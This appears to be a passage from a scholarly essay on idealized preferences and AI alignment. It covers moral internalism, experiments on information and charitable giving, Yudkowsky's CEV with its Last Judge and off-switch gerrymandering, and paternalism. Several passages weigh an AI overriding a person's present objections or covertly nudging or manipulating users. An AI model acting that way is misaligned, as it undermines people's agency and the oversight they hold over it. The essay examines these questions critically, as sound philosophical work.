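Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. Their best argument is that we should change our beliefs to fit the world, whereas we try to change the world to fit our desires. Someone who learns that strangers are starving should stop believing that they are well fed, but has no reason to stop wanting them to be.

Internalism and this Humean view together make trouble for moral facts:

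1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs on their own neither motivate people nor produce anything that does.
3. So moral judgments aren't beliefs.

If the conclusion is true, moral judgments express attitudes, and there is no moral fact for Cal to learn. Someone who hopes that moral facts will change Cal must therefore reject or refine at least one premise. If they reject the first, Cal can learn the fact without being motivated by it. Rejecting the second allows a belief to move him, but then it is puzzling that two people can both believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief when only one of them gives to Oxfam. Anti-Humeans answer that the person who doesn't give must differ in some further belief or have a competing motive.

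The *amoralist* is someone who makes moral judgments but doesn't care about them at all. Externalists find such a person easy to imagine. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* explains that internalists expect us to hesitate before agreeing that this person has really made a moral judgment. An unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that he knows he did wrong may mean only that other people call it wrong.

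It is harder to dismiss a woman who spends 20 years helping the sick and poor, decides she has done enough, and still thinks she ought to continue. The judgment no longer moves her, though she is neither depressed nor insincere. Some internalists now say only that a moral judgment must be suitably connected to judgments that do motivate, such as her own earlier ones or those of her community. This may be a good account of what makes a judgment moral, but it does little to help predict what Cal would do, since he could live among generous people, share their judgment, and still keep his money.

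Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some real people are amoralists. Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, can do well on intelligence tests and reason normally about moral questions. But they often fail to act on their judgments, and they lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material. Critics reply that these patients may not fully grasp moral concepts, or that they may in fact be motivated. The skin test seems a rather indirect measure of what someone wants. Still, these patients are some evidence that a person can keep most of the ability to work out what is right while losing much of the ability to act on it.

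Bromwich (2013) notes that psychopaths and people with depression also come up in this debate. Depression is weak evidence about Cal because it can reduce someone's motivation to do almost anything. A psychopath would be better evidence if he clearly understood how much his victim was suffering and pursued his own goals as energetically as ever.

Smith avoided these counterexamples by limiting his claim to people who are "practically rational". Roskies objects that if this just means wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition. A designer who required the idealized Cal to be practically rational in this sense would face the same problem. The requirement would give Cal a motive he may not have had, though it would sound like an improvement in his reasoning.

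### Would informed people end up agreeing?

Smith once argued that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, though he later gave up that argument. If he had been right, and if those desires included enough concern for strangers, Cal's selfishness would have been a sign that he hadn't finished learning and thinking.

A weaker version of the claim is that most people would converge, whether or not rationality requires it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on the long-term future after advanced AI, asks whether most people with power would meet two separate conditions: reaching an accurate view of what makes the future good, and being significantly motivated to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read earlier drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably meet both under the right circumstances.

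The essay is more pessimistic. If there are moral facts, the moral truth would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate action, people may avoid learning the truth, much as they avoid a lecture about donating to charity. If not, they may learn it and carry on as before. If there are no moral facts, morality may be closer to what each person already wants, but people have less reason to agree. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best.

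That people agree about morality now is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more reflection. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People also may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of moral thought you would no longer see any special reason to favour your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

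Only some of these arguments apply to an AI that follows informed wishes. The AI can predict what Cal would want after a lecture without making him sit through it, and he doesn't have to find his better-informed self appealing. But the AI does need to know what that self would care about, so it matters whether Cal could learn the moral truth and remain unmoved.

Forethought's test is also much harder than Cal's case requires. Forethought thinks that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small disagreements could lose much of it. Cal only needs a *w* above 0.05. Two people could disagree completely about the ideal society in a million years' time and still both want a child to have a malaria net. Forethought itself says that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, partly because health helps with many other goals.

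Wealth might make people more generous even without changing what they care about. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others, and their wants for themselves tend to become less urgent as they get richer. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to Cal once he is twice as rich. If he becomes more than five times as rich while the strangers stay poor, each unit of benefit he gives up brings them more than 100 units, so he now gives even though his *w* is still 0.01.

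However, the very rich give less than this reasoning might suggest. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would produce $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about what richer people would do in the future, but it suggests that self-interested wants can keep growing. Some people might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have more and larger art installations than a rival.

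### Learning about inequality

Experimenters can give people a few facts and see what changes, though they can't give anyone full information. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues recruited nearly 4,000 Americans online for their main experiment, a survey that took about 15 minutes. A randomly chosen group learned where they stood in the income distribution and what they might have earned if growth since 1980 had been shared more equally. They also learned that growth had often been strong when top tax rates were high, and that few estates pay estate tax.

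The information raised the share who called inequality a "very serious problem" from about 29% to 39%, but it changed support for most policies much less. The average tax rate people wanted for the richest 1% rose by only 0.93 percentage points, from about 30%. Support for a higher minimum wage rose by about 3 points, and support for food stamps didn't rise significantly. But support for increasing the estate tax jumped from 17% to about 53%, and this effect was almost unchanged a month later.

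The participants may have cared about the poor but distrusted the government. Over 89% agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. If they thought the government would waste the money, they would have put *b* close to zero and seen little point in a tax, even with a large *w*. Kuziemko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in follow-up experiments. Asking people about matters such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout lowered their trust in government and their support for most programmes for the poor. An exercise meant to create empathy with poor families made poverty seem more serious but barely affected views on policy. When the researchers added concrete details of how existing programmes help such families, support for most of those programmes rose.

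The estate tax result seems to reflect mainly a change of belief, since people had greatly overestimated how many estates pay it. But presentation also mattered, because a purely clinical version of the facts raised support by half, while the original version more than doubled it. We can't infer much about *w* from either result, because most participants could support a tax on large estates without expecting to pay it.

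A later OECD meta-analysis of 84 information treatments from 36 studies, *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution*, found a similar gap between concern and policy preferences. Information had a sizeable effect on people's concern about inequality but only a small one on how much redistribution they wanted. People tended to want more redistribution after learning that they were poorer than they had thought, and less after learning that they were richer. These effects were small on average, but they are what we would expect if people used the new facts partly to work out their own interests.

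Accurate information can also widen disagreement between groups. *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization* (Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom, 2024) reviewed 59 studies and found that groups often react to the same facts in ways that reinforce what they already wanted. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the review's 185 results, information had no significant effect on support for redistribution in 63%, raised it in 23% and lowered it in 14%. This count can miss real effects, because small studies may not detect modest changes, but it gives little reason to expect that facts about inequality will reliably make people more generous.

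Blesse and colleagues then told some of their roughly 3,000 German participants about these disappointing results. Many participants changed their minds about whether information campaigns work, but their support for the campaigns hardly changed. When the researchers asked why an informed public matters, about 40% gave answers about democracy. If people value an informed public for that reason, they shouldn't support information campaigns less after learning that information rarely changes views on redistribution.

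Some experiments found larger effects. Günther and Martorano (2023), in *Inequality, Social Mobility and Redistributive Preferences*, showed Americans a short video. Facts about unequal outcomes increased support for more progressive taxes, and facts about unequal opportunities increased support for redistribution through public spending. *Mind the Income Gaps?* found that information about income gaps can have lasting effects. The choice of facts may therefore matter a lot. Someone who learns that the poor never had a fair chance may come to care about them more, or may apply a principle they already held that people should have what they deserve.

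Experiments with a *veil of ignorance* take information away instead. The idea comes from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested a version of this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). In five studies with 2,508 participants in total, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to put the worst-off members first, and they mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice.

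This is a problem for anyone who hopes full information will make people impartial, since a fully informed person knows their own position. The veil changes the perspective from which people choose and may not change their *w*. But Weidinger and colleagues also found that people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice after learning how it would affect them. Perhaps Cal would be more generous if he learned what strangers need before he learned which side of the transaction he was on.

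### Giving after a story or an argument

Charity experiments come closer to Cal's choice because participants can give up their own money. Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, compared philosophical arguments for giving with a story about a child whose life donations had improved. Some participants read both, and others read a control text, such as a passage from a school physics book. Schwitzgebel reported in Nautilus that in experiments of this kind, moving stories had raised donations but philosophical arguments never had.

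Perhaps the arguments weren't good enough. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for better ones and received 90 entries. According to Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind (2024), Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote the winning entry. They explained that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind with trachoma, then asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight.

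The first part of this argument gives information about *b*, while the second changes the reader's perspective. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) contrasts two ways of changing perspective. One is to imagine being the other person, as the Golden Rule suggests. The other, from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, is to extend the concern we have for people close to us to people further away. The trachoma argument takes the second approach. Reminding parents that they would pay thousands of dollars for their own child's sight gives them no new facts, but it may make them wonder why a stranger's child should matter so much less. If that raises their *w*, a demand for consistency probably contributed more than the price of the treatment.

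*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* tested the contest entries more thoroughly. In the first study, 2,161 people read either a control text or one of five promising arguments. Those who read an argument gave, on average, about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus. That average could mean that one reader in ten went from giving nothing to giving everything, or that most readers gave slightly more. The difference matters for an AI that has to decide what a particular person would want.

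In the second study, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. Arguments worked better if they mentioned children, described specific effects of donating, or emphasized that a small cost could produce a large benefit. Saying that all persons are equivalent helped less. This seems to support informational idealization, because facts about *b* seem to have worked better than the direct claim that a stranger should count as much as oneself.

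But people may not have responded to those facts as information. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, ran three preregistered experiments on donations to people in need. In the first, some participants read a recipient's story, some read an argument like Peter Singer's, and some read numerical results from a cash-transfer programme. Others took the perspective of a reasonable donor or a suffering recipient. All five groups gave more than the control group, and the group that read the story gave the most.

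The researchers then varied the numbers. One group read figures showing that a programme was highly effective, and another read figures showing almost no benefit. Both groups gave roughly the same amount. If people had been comparing *w* × *b* with the cost, the second group should have given less. The figures might have drawn attention to the recipients, or made the charity seem trustworthy. An AI that concluded from these donations that facts had made people care more would be misreading them.

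Participants in these studies had far less than full information. They read a short text about one cause, usually just before deciding what to do with a few dollars they had just acquired. They learned nothing comparable about what the money could do for them, and most charitable appeals don't try to be balanced. The stronger effect of stories also fits what Velleman said about vivid representations, so we can't learn much from it about whether the extra concern came from understanding someone better or just from how the experimenters described them.

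### A class on the ethics of meat

Philosophy classes give people more time to think, and researchers can sometimes follow what students do afterwards. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports on 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to effective charities instead of spending it on luxuries. Students could also watch a video on their topic.

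About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also had records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In a separate test with $10 restaurant vouchers, only 10% of each group's purchases were meat-free, though fewer students than expected used the vouchers.

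The three researchers repeated the study in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). Agreement rose from 37% to 54% after the class. Among 113 students who took the class, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while it stayed about the same among 226 students who hadn't. Half the discussion groups watched footage from factory farms, which had no detectable effect on students' opinions but may have had a small additional effect on what they bought.

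These are the most encouraging results for the idea that learning and reflection make people act less selfishly. The students changed what they bought in ordinary life with their own money, but the cause is unclear. Some may have learned how farms treat animals, which would correct *b*. Others may have come to think that an animal's suffering matters more than they had supposed, which would raise *w*. In the first study, all the instructors who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, so some students may just have wanted to be more like an instructor they admired.

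An experiment by Jalil and colleagues suggests that such changes can fade. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe it, economics students learned about meat's effects on the climate and on their own health. The share of their campus meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to nearly its old level by the end of the academic year. Because the lesson covered health, some students may have eaten less meat for entirely selfish reasons. If the effect of information on Cal also fades, an AI has to decide whether to follow Cal's preferences from a week later or a year later.

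Surprisingly, students who read about charity in the 2020 study were *less* likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries, by 0.25 standard deviations. They may have resented the challenge to their spending. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues also suggest that these students may have appreciated more vividly how much they would have to give up, or had a broader idea of what counts as a luxury, since Singer's examples include spending $200 a month on restaurant meals. Something similar could happen to Ben, who wishes to be generous before he learns how much he would have to give up.

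A single class provides much less than full information, so it is also useful to look at people who think about ethics for decades. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on behavior such as donating to charity, giving blood, answering students' emails and stealing library books, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. In related research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but reported eating it about as often.

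This fits Forethought's distinction between reaching a moral view and being moved by it, though internalists can say that the judgment did motivate the professors but their appetite for meat was stronger. Ethics may also attract people who would have behaved worse without it. And knowing a lot of moral philosophy isn't the same as knowing what strangers' lives are like, since a professor could read every paper on famine relief without picturing one hungry family in detail.

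### Measuring *w* directly

To find out whether information makes people care more, researchers need to measure how much weight people put on strangers separately from how much they believe their help would achieve. A fairly simple test could use pain. Each participant would hold a hand in ice water for one minute to learn what it is like, then decide whether to do another minute to spare strangers a total of 10 minutes, 20 minutes, and so on. If each minute is about equally unpleasant for everyone, *b* is the number of minutes spared, which the participant knows.

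A participant's *w* is roughly 1 divided by the number at which they agree. Someone like Cal would accept another minute only to spare strangers more than 100 minutes. If he spends several weeks learning about these strangers' lives and then agrees at 15, his *w* has risen to about 0.067, and with *b* at 20 he would give his money away. If his answer is still 100 but he donates more to charity, learning the facts has probably corrected his beliefs about what donations do. Because each person answers for a whole range of numbers, researchers could also see whether people respond to the amount of suffering at all. Participants in the experiments by Vieira and colleagues apparently didn't.

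The information should cover much more than a leaflet could. Organizers of deliberative polls bring together a random sample of citizens for a weekend, give them balanced briefing material and let them question experts with opposing views. A longer version of this format could cover many ways of helping strangers and describe just as vividly what participants could do for themselves and their families. An AI tutor could answer each person's questions for weeks at little cost. It could also nudge them towards generosity without anyone noticing, so researchers would need to compare tutors with different instructions. A control group should spend just as long discussing an unrelated subject, because a few weeks of friendly conversation might make people kinder whatever they talk about.

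The researchers should first ask participants whether they wish they cared more about strangers. Otherwise, they couldn't use the first ice-water test to distinguish people like Ben from people like Cal. If information raised *w* only for people like Ben, informed wishes would come closer to self-endorsed improvement, and Cal would still keep his money. If it also raised *w* for people like Cal, and the change lasted, designers would have much less reason to impose better motives on him.

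## Who may decide which motives are better

If Cal learns everything and his *w* stays at 0.01, anyone who still wants his idealized self to give has to choose a higher number for him. A strict utilitarian would choose 1, Ben would choose 0.1, and someone who admires self-reliance might leave it at 0.01. An AI that acted on the result would be carrying out the chooser's values in Cal's name. This is the usual objection to imposed motivational idealization. The usual reply is that somebody also has to decide which facts Cal sees and how vividly he sees them, so informing him also depends on a designer's values.

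### Taking over the world by proxy

In 2004 Yudkowsky considered an AI that gave extra weight to the wishes of wise and kind people. Most of us think some people are wiser and kinder than others, but the AI would need a test to pick them out. If the programmers wrote that test, he argued, they would be "taking over the world by proxy", because they would be choosing the people who chose the policies. He also suggested that if our best people weren't good enough, we would have to extrapolate them further, and then we might as well extrapolate everyone.

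He was writing about how to select leaders, but the argument applies at least as well to motives. A programmer who gives kind people more votes still has to find kind people and accept what they want, while one who makes everyone kind, by their own definition of kindness, can skip both steps.

Yudkowsky applied the same rule to rights. When a questioner worried that a majority of extrapolated people might coerce a minority, Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights. He refused to write one into the AI himself because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Programmers could refuse to run the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and stop it, but they could not adjust the outcome.

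A programmer can use an off switch to steer the outcome, though, by rejecting one version after another until they like the result. Yudkowsky called this gerrymandering. He would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Picking one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits, so three tries give log₂ 3, or about 1.6, and sixteen give 4. He thought programmers should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen tries, and should rethink their whole approach after the first failure.

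He would let an AI search by varying how far it extrapolated people, provided that it looked only for agreement, tried few settings and accepted the first adequate result. Such a search selects for agreement regardless of what people agree on. It still isn't perfectly neutral, since people may find it easier to agree on comfort than on sacrifice.

### Advice for an opponent

Programmers need some reason to accept these limits, especially if they are sure of their own values. Yudkowsky imagines Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Everyone else wants the programmers to ignore Dennis. But the programmers will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so nobody else can ask for the world either, and all advice has to be general.

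Yudkowsky's harder case is a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled, cautious and afraid that a mistake of theirs will ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence, and resolve to follow it themselves. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he would never do it. He might accept advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would lead both sides to the same instructions, which are to distrust your present self, extrapolate a better-informed self who is closer to who you wish to be, and include the whole world.

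"Make people kinder" does badly on this test because the terrorists would apply their own idea of kindness. "Tell people the truth" does better, though partly because each side expects the truth to favour it, and at least one of them is wrong. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as knowledge. They could check a weather forecast together, but the terrorists might also count revelation.

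*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) praises this story for stating assumptions that alignment researchers usually leave unstated, but rejects its idea that all humanity shares a hidden goal. It draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between thin morality, which very different societies share, and thick morality, which belongs to a particular way of life. The paper considers preventing bad futures a thick goal even though it sounds thin, which seems right once people have to say which futures are bad.

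The paper also presents the story as ending with both sides discovering that they want the same thing, but Yudkowsky claimed less. He didn't know whether two such projects would have anything to fight over, and thought they could cooperate as long as neither side knew. That cooperation is fragile, because a good enough forecast of the outcome could end it. He also admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

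### Which hypothetical self?

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) starts from a person who wants to follow only their own values. Even this person has to decide how to idealize themselves. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something that no human has a concept for and that probably isn't conscious. He warns the actual Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

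A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Readers think afterwards that it showed them something they had missed, while someone who hasn't read it may think that it brainwashes people. If reading it would lower Ann's *w* from 0.1 to zero, the informed Ann gives only if the AI leaves the novel off her list.

Carlsmith considers ways to choose the right procedure and finds problems with each. One way is to rely on something independent of the person. Full information is the most attractive choice because it includes everything a person could learn from the world. But if ordinary knowledge doesn't help people settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake, perfect knowledge may not help either.

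One could instead use the procedure the person now favours, but people are often torn about this too, and they can choose badly, for example by agreeing to look at a pattern that will scramble their minds. It is also unclear why wishes about desires should override the desires themselves, because Harriet's sadism and her wish to be rid of it are both desires. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds the same difficulty in designing AI systems, since people have preferences at several levels and nothing settles which has authority.

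The last candidate is the procedure that the person would favour once idealized. This is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. It is also too easy to satisfy, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are advisers, and that the actual person has to choose which of them to heed. By choosing, people partly create their values instead of only discovering them. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. One commenter objected that nobody can pick advisers from a standpoint outside themselves, so the choice will depend on who the person already happens to be. Carlsmith replied that he had meant only that a person who takes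 responsibility for choosing no longer needs one adviser to be the true standard, not that the advisers' disagreements would disappear.

This works less well for an AI that acts without asking. The friend can't reject Voldemort if he never meets him, so the designer has to choose in advance which self the AI will follow. The choice isn't hopeless, because the candidate selves may agree about a lot. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats.

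### Small steps

In a reply to the essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that asking what an idealized self would think is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't work as a definition of what is good. He said it helps most when people are too busy fending off a catastrophe, or fighting each other, to think properly. He suggested taking small steps, with people at each step approving the next. Another commenter gave the everyday example of someone cold and exhausted with a hard philosophy problem, who should first get warm and sleep, and might organize a conference if they had more money.

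Christiano expects this method to lose its value quickly. Once people have fixed whatever is most obviously wrong, they will face hard questions about which further improvements are best. He also thinks that even the steps that seem simple involve value judgments. A person has conflicting desires, and an early improvement can strengthen some against others, just as an early reform can change who holds power in a group. For example, sleep helps people think, but it might also reduce the anger that made someone want to fight an injustice.

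As Fia's case showed, approval at each step doesn't rule out slow drift either. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a bad change that the next self can't detect. The chance of avoiding all such changes is about 97% over three steps (0.99³), but only about 37% over a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰).

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* takes Carlsmith's argument further by asking how someone would set up a long period of reflection. Years alone might distort your values, but any companions would influence them. If the outside world were paused, you would lose the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote themselves to other people's problems. An AI assistant that tried to be neutral would still have to decide how to word things. Somebody who can be trusted to make these decisions in advance can presumably also be trusted to form some moral convictions in advance,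 especially since most people have had more practice judging cruelty than designing virtual-reality thought experiments.

The essay therefore recommends neither deferring completely to future reflection nor refusing to reflect any further. A similar comment under Carlsmith's essay points out that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring. If that is right, a designer shouldn't extrapolate everyone equally far. A person who has no idea what matters might welcome a long extrapolation, while someone who has spent 30 years working against torture might want the AI to keep that commitment fixed.

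Wei Dai, who has written widely on the philosophy of alignment, hopes for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) that would identify the right way to reflect on values and be so convincing that everyone accepts it. Dai thinks problems of this kind probably require such a breakthrough. With it, designers would no longer be imposing their own choice of procedure.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), thinks there may be no such answer, at least in ethics. People may want an AI to extend their moral concepts in a particular way because it is their way, not because it is correct. Different people may then want different extensions, so asking "whose version of philosophy?" is much like asking "aligned to whom?". He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue than an AI that everyone must trust to reflect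 without limit. He argues that we need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path. Manipulation is the exception that worries him most, because people will soon rely on AIs that could manipulate them in ways they can't follow. Those AIs need to extend the human concept of manipulation much as humans would.

### How vivid and how altruistic

Suppose a designer can set both how vividly the AI presents the facts to the idealized Cal and the value of Cal's *w*.

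There is a good case that idealizing knowledge and idealizing motivation both let in the designer's values. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) discusses nudges, which influence choices through the way options are presented. An employer can enrol workers in a retirement plan and let them opt out, or leave them out and let them opt in. The form needs a default, and a worker who wants the other option has to spend time and attention to switch. Similarly, if the AI shows Cal ten films, it has to choose among 3,628,800 possible orders. That choice takes almost 22 bits, far more than the 4 bits needed to choose among sixteen tries at designing an AI.

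The designer's influence is at most that figure. If Cal makes the same choice after every order, the order has no influence on it, and a simulation accurate enough to idealize him could sample thousands of orders to check. The designer can't test *w* in the same way. Cal gives at every value above 0.05 and keeps his money at every value below it, so somebody must first decide which values to include in the test.

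Designers can check the films' facts against the world, but they can't check *w* this way. *Position* describes its standards as an objectivity "of means, not of ends" and compares them to John Rawls's primary goods, which people can use whatever their aims. True beliefs are useful in this way, but one accurate film can still move Cal more than another.

However, opponents could partly agree on a fair presentation. Suppose someone who wants Cal to give the money away makes one film, and someone who wants him to keep it makes another of the same length. Each removes the errors from the other's film, and they toss a coin to decide which one Cal sees first. Both could accept this procedure without knowing how Cal will choose, so it meets the standard of being advice that one would want an opponent to follow.

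Suppose they try to settle *w* by averaging their proposals. If one proposes 1 and the other proposes 0.01, they arrive at 0.505. If the first had proposed 10, they would have arrived at about 5. Each can therefore move the result in their favor by exaggerating, and no fact can show that they did, whereas a film-maker who exaggerates the number of deaths can be caught.

So the two choices differ in kind only in that accuracy can correct one of them. Otherwise they differ in degree. A designer who picks the film that raises Cal's *w* to 0.06 *because* Cal will then give his money away has set his *w* indirectly, but one who picks it by coin toss has not, even though Cal may still end up giving. If accurate presentations lead Cal to different choices, the AI should treat his informed wish as unsettled and leave his money where it is.

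*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what an AI should aim at from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will do. Correcting Cal's beliefs is mostly epistemic, but choosing between accurate films is partly normative. The reply to the original charge therefore shows that informational idealization isn't value-free, but not that picking a film is as partisan as picking a number for someone's altruism.

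Designers can't avoid these choices, so how they make them matters. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that values strongly influence empirical alignment research, that researchers handle this badly, and that they should disclose those values and invite criticism from the public. Designers could publish both films and what Cal chose after watching them in each order. They could also publish his new *w*, but Cal could do little with it except object.

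### When someone has heard the argument and still says no

Paternalism means overriding people's wishes for their own good. Yudkowsky wouldn't let Fred's friends do this once Fred has heard the argument, though he makes exceptions for cases such as parents and children. He distrusts any politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But he also imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily tells the genie to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing someone by giving them such a genie and shooting them.

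The genie case supports refusing to help Fred, but it doesn't show that the genie may stop him from pursuing the wish by himself. Stopping him needs a stronger justification than refusing to help, as does taking the glass of bleach out of someone's hand. Giving away Cal's money would need an even stronger one.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots act as fiduciaries, putting the user's interests first as a lawyer must put a client's. The paper argues that a fiduciary, as an adviser and not a moral authority, needn't be so overbearing as to refuse when a user asks for the best vape. It should consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. On these criteria, there is a strong case for stopping the thirsty person even if they dismiss the warning, because the harm is immediate, severe and almost certain.

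There is almost no such case against Cal, who isn't harming himself. Someone could still argue that the strangers' needs justify taking his money, just as governments take money through taxes. But then they should defend the transfer by appealing to those needs rather than by claiming that a better Cal would want it.

Later approval also counts for more in the bleach case. The thirsty person can have the glass tested and see that the helper was right, judging by the same concern for their own life that they had before. If the AI raises Cal's *w* and he then thanks it, his gratitude comes from the motive the AI installed, and Carlsmith's paperclip convert would be just as grateful.

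An assistant can avoid some of these conflicts by asking first. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses a proposal that an assistant suggest new ways of acting for its user but get permission before adopting them. It also asks whether assistants should preserve people's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes, and what would make a change legitimate. Permission can make a change legitimate only if the assistant hasn't manufactured it. *Constructive Alignment* points out that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they come to want just by checking that it satisfies the preferences they express. An AI could argue with Cal every evening until he agreed, so if it may act once he is persuaded, it also needs a rule about when it must stop persuading him.

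Under CEV, the AI would avoid the argument. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI that debated with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt people by discouraging them from working out their own philosophies. He wanted it to "shut up and help". Nobody would have to agree with it, and he denied that it had any moral authority. But in ordinary life, Fred was protected because he could hear the argument and reject it. Under CEV, he never hears it. The AI predicts what he would say after years of argument, and his present objection is only one consideration. Yudkowsky hoped to limit the damage by having the AI set a few background rules that people could understand, instead of managing individual lives. He also wanted direct votes to take over as people's decisions came closer to their volitions.

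Yudkowsky did not treat present objections as final because he thought something about even a good future would horrify us. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. But people would also be horrified by a future that had gone badly wrong, so a Last Judge who looked at the outcome would have to work out which kind of horror they were feeling. Yudkowsky would let the Judge decide only whether to run the AI or shut it down.

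## What an AI would do if informed people stayed selfish

A Last Judge might have no trouble understanding the predicted future, in which people had learned everything and were still selfish. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried about what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice as an AI extrapolated their wishes. That 20% could account for all the famous acts of kindness, so we might not learn much about the other 80% from history.

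A selfish majority wouldn't vote to hurt themselves, but they might adopt a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create conscious minds and torture them. Of the six billion people then alive, only the 20% who care about fairness would lose anything under this rule. The majority could also rewrite the AI's goal to count only their own wishes, or make sure the nice minority grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under his own proposal.

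Arbital later described a harsher version, the "selfish bastards" problem. In this scenario, 90% of people would, after any reasonable extrapolation, endorse a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them or own them as slaves. Further facts, arguments or self-knowledge would not change their minds.

CEV considers how strongly people want things, so the larger group doesn't always win. Suppose 100 people each have 10 units of influence to spend across all the AI's decisions. If 90 of them spend 1 unit each on a right to own artificial minds, and the other 10 spend all their units opposing it, the opponents win by 100 to 90. According to Arbital, a small group of committed vegans would probably be able to protect animals in this way, since few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence. But if the 90 enjoy being masters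 enough to spend 2 units each, they win by 180 to 100, and the selfish-bastards case assumes that they do.

People would vote this way only if they cared even less about artificial minds than Cal cares about strangers. Suppose that under the rule, each owner would gain 1 unit by keeping 20 minds that each lost 1 unit, and 1,800 minds would suffer in total. If Cal gave artificial minds the same weight as strangers and ignored other owners' gains, he would count the minds' suffering as a loss of 0.01 × 1,800 = 18 units, against his own gain of 1, and vote against the rule. If it passed anyway, he would keep his own 20 minds, because he would count their suffering as a loss of only 0.2 units. Similarly, someone can vote for a petrol tax and keep driving to work until it takes effect.

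So the 90% must give each mind a weight of less than 1/1,800. That sounds extreme, though many people who are decent to strangers seem to give almost no weight to a chicken in a factory farm.

Cal's two answers also show why it matters whether an AI asks people about general rules or grants their wishes one at a time. Yudkowsky preferred to start by asking humanity as a whole, for a different reason. A collective AI could later decide to give each person their own domain, but an AI that began with separate domains could not change the rules between them.

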